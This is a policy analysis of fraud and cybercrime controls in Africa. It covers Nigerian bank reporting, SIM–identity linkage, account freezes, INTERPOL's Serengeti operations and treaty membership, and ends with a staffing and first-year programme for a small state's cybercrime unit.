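Nigerian banks show what can happen when institutions don't report fraud. They share a portal that lists 13,417 suspected fraudsters. An official quoted in allAfrica's *13,417 Nigerian Fraudsters Listed On Person of Interest Portal* said that fraud reporting fell by about 34 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and that many cases involved insiders, including former bankers. Some had moved to another institution because the first one never reported them. A regulator could discourage this by making a bank that failed to report someone pay for that person's later frauds.

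A reporting rule can produce more reports than a small regulator can read. The rule should start with a few serious types of incident and add others only when staff can respond to the reports they already receive.

### Fraud controls at banks and phone companies

Nigeria has gone furthest in linking phone numbers to people. Anyone registering a SIM card must give a National Identification Number, which the phone company checks against the national register. Banks identify customers by a similar Bank Verification Number, which Nigeria has integrated with the national one. A synthetic identity should fail these checks because an invented person is not in the register.

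The controls don't stop someone who uses a real person's stolen details or pays people to lend their accounts. INTERPOL cites a survey in which almost 77 per cent of Africans exposed to fraud had heard of this lending, known as money muling, but only 12 per cent understood its legal consequences.

The most complete figures, from the company that runs Nigeria's interbank payments, show that losses to electronic payment fraud fell 51 per cent, from 52.26 billion naira in 2024 to 25.85 billion (about $19 million) in 2025. In *Electronic Payment Fraud Trends in Nigeria's Banking Sector*, Ejalonibu, Obot and Nandi (2026) attribute the drop to joint work by regulators, banks and security agencies as well as to the linked identity numbers.

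The number of fraud cases fell by only 4 per cent, from 70,111 to 67,518, according to The Issues Magazine's *Banks record 51% fall in fraud losses to N25.9 billion*. Because total losses fell by 51 per cent, the average loss per case dropped from about 745,000 naira to 383,000. Better identity checks should mainly reduce the number of successful frauds, so the smaller average loss may owe more to banks blocking payments sooner, or to a few very large thefts that raised the average in 2024.

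Underreporting could also explain part of the fall, as bne IntelliNews' *Nigeria launches identity risk management system to curb SIM swap fraud* notes. It probably can't explain most of it. If unreported cases of average size accounted for the whole 34 per cent drop in reporting, including them would add about 9 per cent to the year's losses, and the total would still be about 46 per cent below 2024.

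INTERPOL's claim that linking SIM cards to identity numbers significantly reduced fraud in 2024 has weaker support. The headline of the article it cites is about the 59.7 million phone lines the policy erased, and payment losses in 2024 were twice those in 2025. Nigeria's president made the same claim in September 2025, but Vanguard's report of it includes no supporting figures.

INTERPOL's account of fraud moving to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania relies on Sumsub, an identity-check company. A higher fraud rate in Cameroon doesn't show that the same criminals moved there. The evidence on Tanzania is mixed, because INTERPOL also credits stricter SIM registration there with a 19 per cent fall in attempted mobile money fraud. Still, a fraudster who works by phone can easily change countries, so a government should expect some of the fraud it stops to reappear in neighbouring countries.

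The link between a phone number and a person also goes out of date, because phone companies reissue unused numbers. The Guardian Nigeria's *How SIM card vulnerability exposes Nigeria’s digital trust gaps* describes a 24-year-old woman who bought a SIM card and registered it properly in May 2025. Police arrested her that October because they connected the number with a kidnapping.

Governments may also fail to use the data they collect. In *Assessing Nigeria's Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage*, an intelligence specialist told HumAngle that security agencies had failed to use the data to track terrorists, and that connecting the agencies' systems would have helped.

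Nigeria's newest control lets banks check a phone number before a payment clears. Under a 2026 agreement between the central bank and the telecoms regulator, banks can see whether the number has recently been moved to a new SIM card, reassigned to another customer or flagged as suspicious, according to TechCabal's *Nigerian banks will now verify fraud-linked mobile numbers under new CBN–NCC agreement*. The system is too new to have results, but a poorer state could copy the idea without a national identity register, because phone companies already know when they replaced a SIM card.

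None of these checks stops a victim who believes a deepfake and sends the money willingly. Banks can delay a first large payment to a new recipient, which gives the victim time to reconsider and the police time to act.

### Freezing accounts quickly

Banks can often spot a suspicious transfer, but INTERPOL finds that they lack the legal authority or technical means to freeze an account without a court order, and getting one can take weeks or months. A temporary freeze law lets a bank hold the disputed sum for perhaps 72 hours after a report, while the police ask a court for a longer order. If the money has already moved, the first bank alerts the next one.

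Freezes work best on large transfers that someone reports at once, such as the $7.9 million that Senegalese police saved for a petroleum company. Freezing smaller accounts yields less. Police in 21 countries blocked 720 accounts and seized $3 million in 2024, according to ABC News' *Interpol arrests 300 people in a global crackdown*. That is an average of at most about $4,200 per account, so many were probably almost empty.

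A freeze usually fails once criminals have converted the money into cryptocurrency or withdrawn it as cash. It can also leave an innocent trader unable to buy stock, and a government could use it against its critics. The law should therefore limit a freeze to the disputed amount, end it automatically unless a judge extends it, and require the bank to tell the customer.

### Evidence from platforms

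Police who want evidence from a social media company usually need to ask it first to preserve the data and then to hand them over. Companies may release basic account details voluntarily, but private messages usually require a court order from the company's own country, which police obtain through mutual legal assistance.

INTERPOL reports that 44 per cent of countries saw cooperation with private companies improve, down from 89 per cent in earlier assessments. Cooperation itself may not have got worse, because these figures count only countries where it improved.

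The Budapest Convention's protocol on electronic evidence would let police ask foreign companies directly for subscriber details. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it but only two had ratified, according to CADE, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. For now, a small state benefits most from having one officer who knows each company's procedure and asks the company to preserve the data on the day a victim complains.

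### Operation Serengeti 2.0

Police from 18 African countries and Britain carried out Operation Serengeti 2.0 from June to August 2025. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports 1,209 arrests, $97.4 million recovered and 11,432 pieces of "malicious infrastructure" taken down. teiss reports 87,858 victims. Britain's foreign ministry paid for the programme behind the operation.

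Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* lists seven security companies, including Kaspersky, Fortinet and Trend Micro, and two nonprofits (the Shadowserver Foundation and Cybercrime Atlas) that supplied intelligence, guidance and training. Before the operation, the participating countries received lists of suspicious internet addresses, website domains and servers that criminals use to control infected machines. Investigators also attended workshops on cryptocurrency, ransomware and searching public sources.

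Security companies monitor networks in many countries at once, which no national police force can do. They also choose what to share with governments, and they sell products to those governments.

INTERPOL highlighted three countries:

- Angola closed 25 cryptocurrency mining centres that 60 Chinese nationals were running illegally. Police confiscated 45 illicit power stations and equipment worth more than $37 million.
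- Zambia arrested 15 people over its $300 million investment fraud, and was still looking for their collaborators abroad. Police also found a scam centre and seized 372 forged passports.
- Côte d'Ivoire arrested the main suspect in an inheritance scam that began in Germany and cost its victims about $1.6 million.

INTERPOL does not break down the $97.4 million. If the total includes the Angolan equipment, at most about $60 million was money or other property. Illegal mining steals electricity rather than victims' savings. The operation shows that African police can act together against online crime, but INTERPOL attributes none of these cases to AI and reports no convictions, so the operation provides little evidence about AI misuse.

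INTERPOL's 2026 report on African cyberthreats conflicts with the earlier announcement of the operation. It dates the operation to early 2025, reports 120 arrests and mentions Uganda, which is not on the list of participants. The error seems to have carried over into INTERPOL's later claim that four operations, including this one, led to more than 1,500 arrests. The four totals add up to 1,605 if this operation led to 120 arrests, but to 2,694 if it led to 1,209, the figure in the earlier announcement. The earlier announcement is more credible because it came out as the operation ended and names the participants.

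The table compares Serengeti 2.0 with three later operations.

| Operation | Countries | Arrests | Linked losses | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0, June–August 2025 | 19 | 1,209 | $485 million | $97.4 million | 20% |
| Sentinel, October–November 2025 | 19 | 574 | $21 million | $3 million | 14% |
| Red Card 2.0, December 2025–January 2026 | 16 | 651 | $45 million | $4.3 million | 10% |
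| Serengeti III, June–August 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | $385 million | $105 million | 27% |

The figures for Serengeti III come from INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the United States took part this time alongside 20 African countries, and that Meta was among the private partners. In Uganda, police arrested 365 foreign nationals over call centres that sold fake investments to pensioners in Asia. Across the operation, police disrupted 10,909 malicious networks, almost as many as the year before, which suggests that criminals replace the networks they lose.

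### Did the operation depend on a treaty?

Countries could join Serengeti 2.0 without belonging to a cybercrime treaty. The table uses the AU's July 2024 list for the Malabo Convention and the Council of Europe's records of the states where the Budapest Convention was in force during the operation.

| Treaty membership | African participants |
|---|---|
| Both conventions | Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal |
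| Malabo only | Angola, Zambia |
| Budapest only | Benin, Cameroon, Nigeria |
| Neither | Chad, Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Kenya, Seychelles, South Africa, Tanzania, Zimbabwe |

Eight of the 18 countries belonged to neither convention, or seven if the Democratic Republic of Congo had already joined Malabo by then. INTERPOL's constitution provides for police to help each other "within the limits of the laws existing in the different countries", according to its *Legal documents*. Each force could therefore act on the shared intelligence under its national law. Some of those laws borrow from the treaties, so the treaties probably had an indirect influence.

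Treaties matter more after the arrests. Zambia needs evidence from abroad to find the remaining suspects. It is a party to the Malabo Convention but not the Budapest Convention, and the Malabo Convention does not oblige anyone to supply that evidence. Côte d'Ivoire and Germany are both parties to the Budapest Convention, which gives them a legal basis for exchanging evidence about the inheritance scam. INTERPOL does not say whether they used the convention.

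### Readiness or shared law?

In the analysis that allAfrica republished in October 2026, Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa's problem is readiness. A single fraud may leave evidence with a mobile money company, a bank, a phone company and a cryptocurrency exchange in different countries, and investigators lose time when nobody knows who should answer a request. Skweyiya-Gushu proposes a regular continental exercise modelled on Locked Shields, a NATO-linked event in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026. African police, banks, regulators, phone companies and emergency response teams would practise responding to an attack on mobile money, a power network or an identity system.

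Africa has already held a smaller exercise of this kind. In July 2025, INTERPOL and the International Telecommunication Union ran a drill in Brazzaville that tested how national response teams coordinate during large attacks. There is no published measure of whether it made later responses faster, so the case for exercises rests mainly on common sense and the experience of richer countries.

Police find it harder to cooperate across borders without shared law. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) points out that African states define cybercrime differently and have different standards for evidence, interception and mutual legal assistance, so police in one country may collect evidence that a court in another cannot use. Half the countries in INTERPOL's survey reported significant difficulties with cross-border cases, which they blamed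 on inconsistent definitions, missing emergency procedures and different rules on how long companies keep data.

Shared law can also limit what police may do, including when they may intercept a call and whose data they may send abroad. Exercises teach police to act quickly but don't set these limits. Treaties do not guarantee good limits, since the Malabo Convention's interception rule is loose and governments that ratified it have prosecuted journalists.

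The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Skweyiya-Gushu accepts that investigators need a legal basis, while Chatham House wants the AU to begin with model laws, shared definitions and peer review, none of which requires ratification. allAfrica's *Lofa Senator Urges African Govts to Integrate Cybersecurity Into Nat'l Security* (2026) reports that Momo Cyrus, a Liberian senator, made both points at a conference in Abuja. Cyrus said that treaties are important for cooperation across borders, but that laws also need money, trained investigators and oversight.

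The main disagreement is over whether governments should work on readiness or treaties first. Serengeti 2.0 supports starting with readiness, because countries outside both treaties could still join the operation and make arrests. That argument would weaken if many of the cases later collapsed for lack of foreign evidence, which only conviction figures could show. A small state should therefore build its working contacts now and pursue only one treaty, the Budapest Convention, which offers a route to evidence in the United States.

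### A minimum programme for a small state

A ten-person cybercrime unit in a state with a small regulator cannot run a desk around the clock by itself. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time officers, and about five with leave and sickness, which is half the unit.

A workable division of staff would be two officers for banks and phone companies, one for platforms and foreign requests, one for incident reports, four investigators, one forensic examiner and a head of unit. They would take turns on call outside office hours.

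In the first year, the state should:

1. Get a named contact, reachable at night, at every bank, mobile money company and phone company. This takes weeks and needs no new law.
2. Have the central bank and telecoms regulator require a check for recent SIM swaps before large payments, and a delay on first large payments to new recipients.
3. Create a 72-hour freeze, through the central bank's existing powers if they allow it and otherwise through a short bill. The same bill can cover fake intimate images.
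4. Introduce one incident form, with a 72-hour deadline, for banks, phone companies and essential public services. The regulator and the police unit should receive it together.
5. Put the security conditions into the government's standard contract.
6. Ask for an invitation to the Budapest Convention if the state is not already a party. The process is slow, so it should start early.

The regulator should publish how long freezes take, how much money victims get back and how many cases end in conviction. Nigeria's central bank is planning industry scorecards and targets for reducing fraud, according to allAfrica's *Losses to Fraud in Banks Decline, CBN Intensifies Measures*.

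A state should share with its neighbours the services it would rarely use alone or needs at all hours. Five countries could staff a night desk by lending one officer each. They could also share a forensic laboratory, which INTERPOL recommends for countries with few resources, and train investigators at the regional cyber security school in Dakar. Sharing warnings about phone numbers and accounts used in fraud is most urgent, because criminals can move when one country tightens its checks. Each warning needs an expiry date and a way to appeal, because phone numbers are reassigned and an outdated warning could get an innocent person arrested in any of the five countries. West African states could build this cooperation into the cyber security and cybercrime strategy that ECOWAS is preparing for 2027–2032.

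**The state should skip or postpone some measures.** It does not need to run its own tests of advanced models for dangerous abilities, because it can use results from foreign institutes. It should not try to link every SIM card to an identity number until it has a reliable identity register, since people missing from the register would lose their phones and often their mobile money. INTERPOL recommends deepfake detection tools and phone-tracking equipment for police units, but a unit of ten can wait to get both. Detection tools go out of date as fakes improve. Phone trackers are of little use against fraudsters in other countries, and they would let the police follow anyone inside the country.
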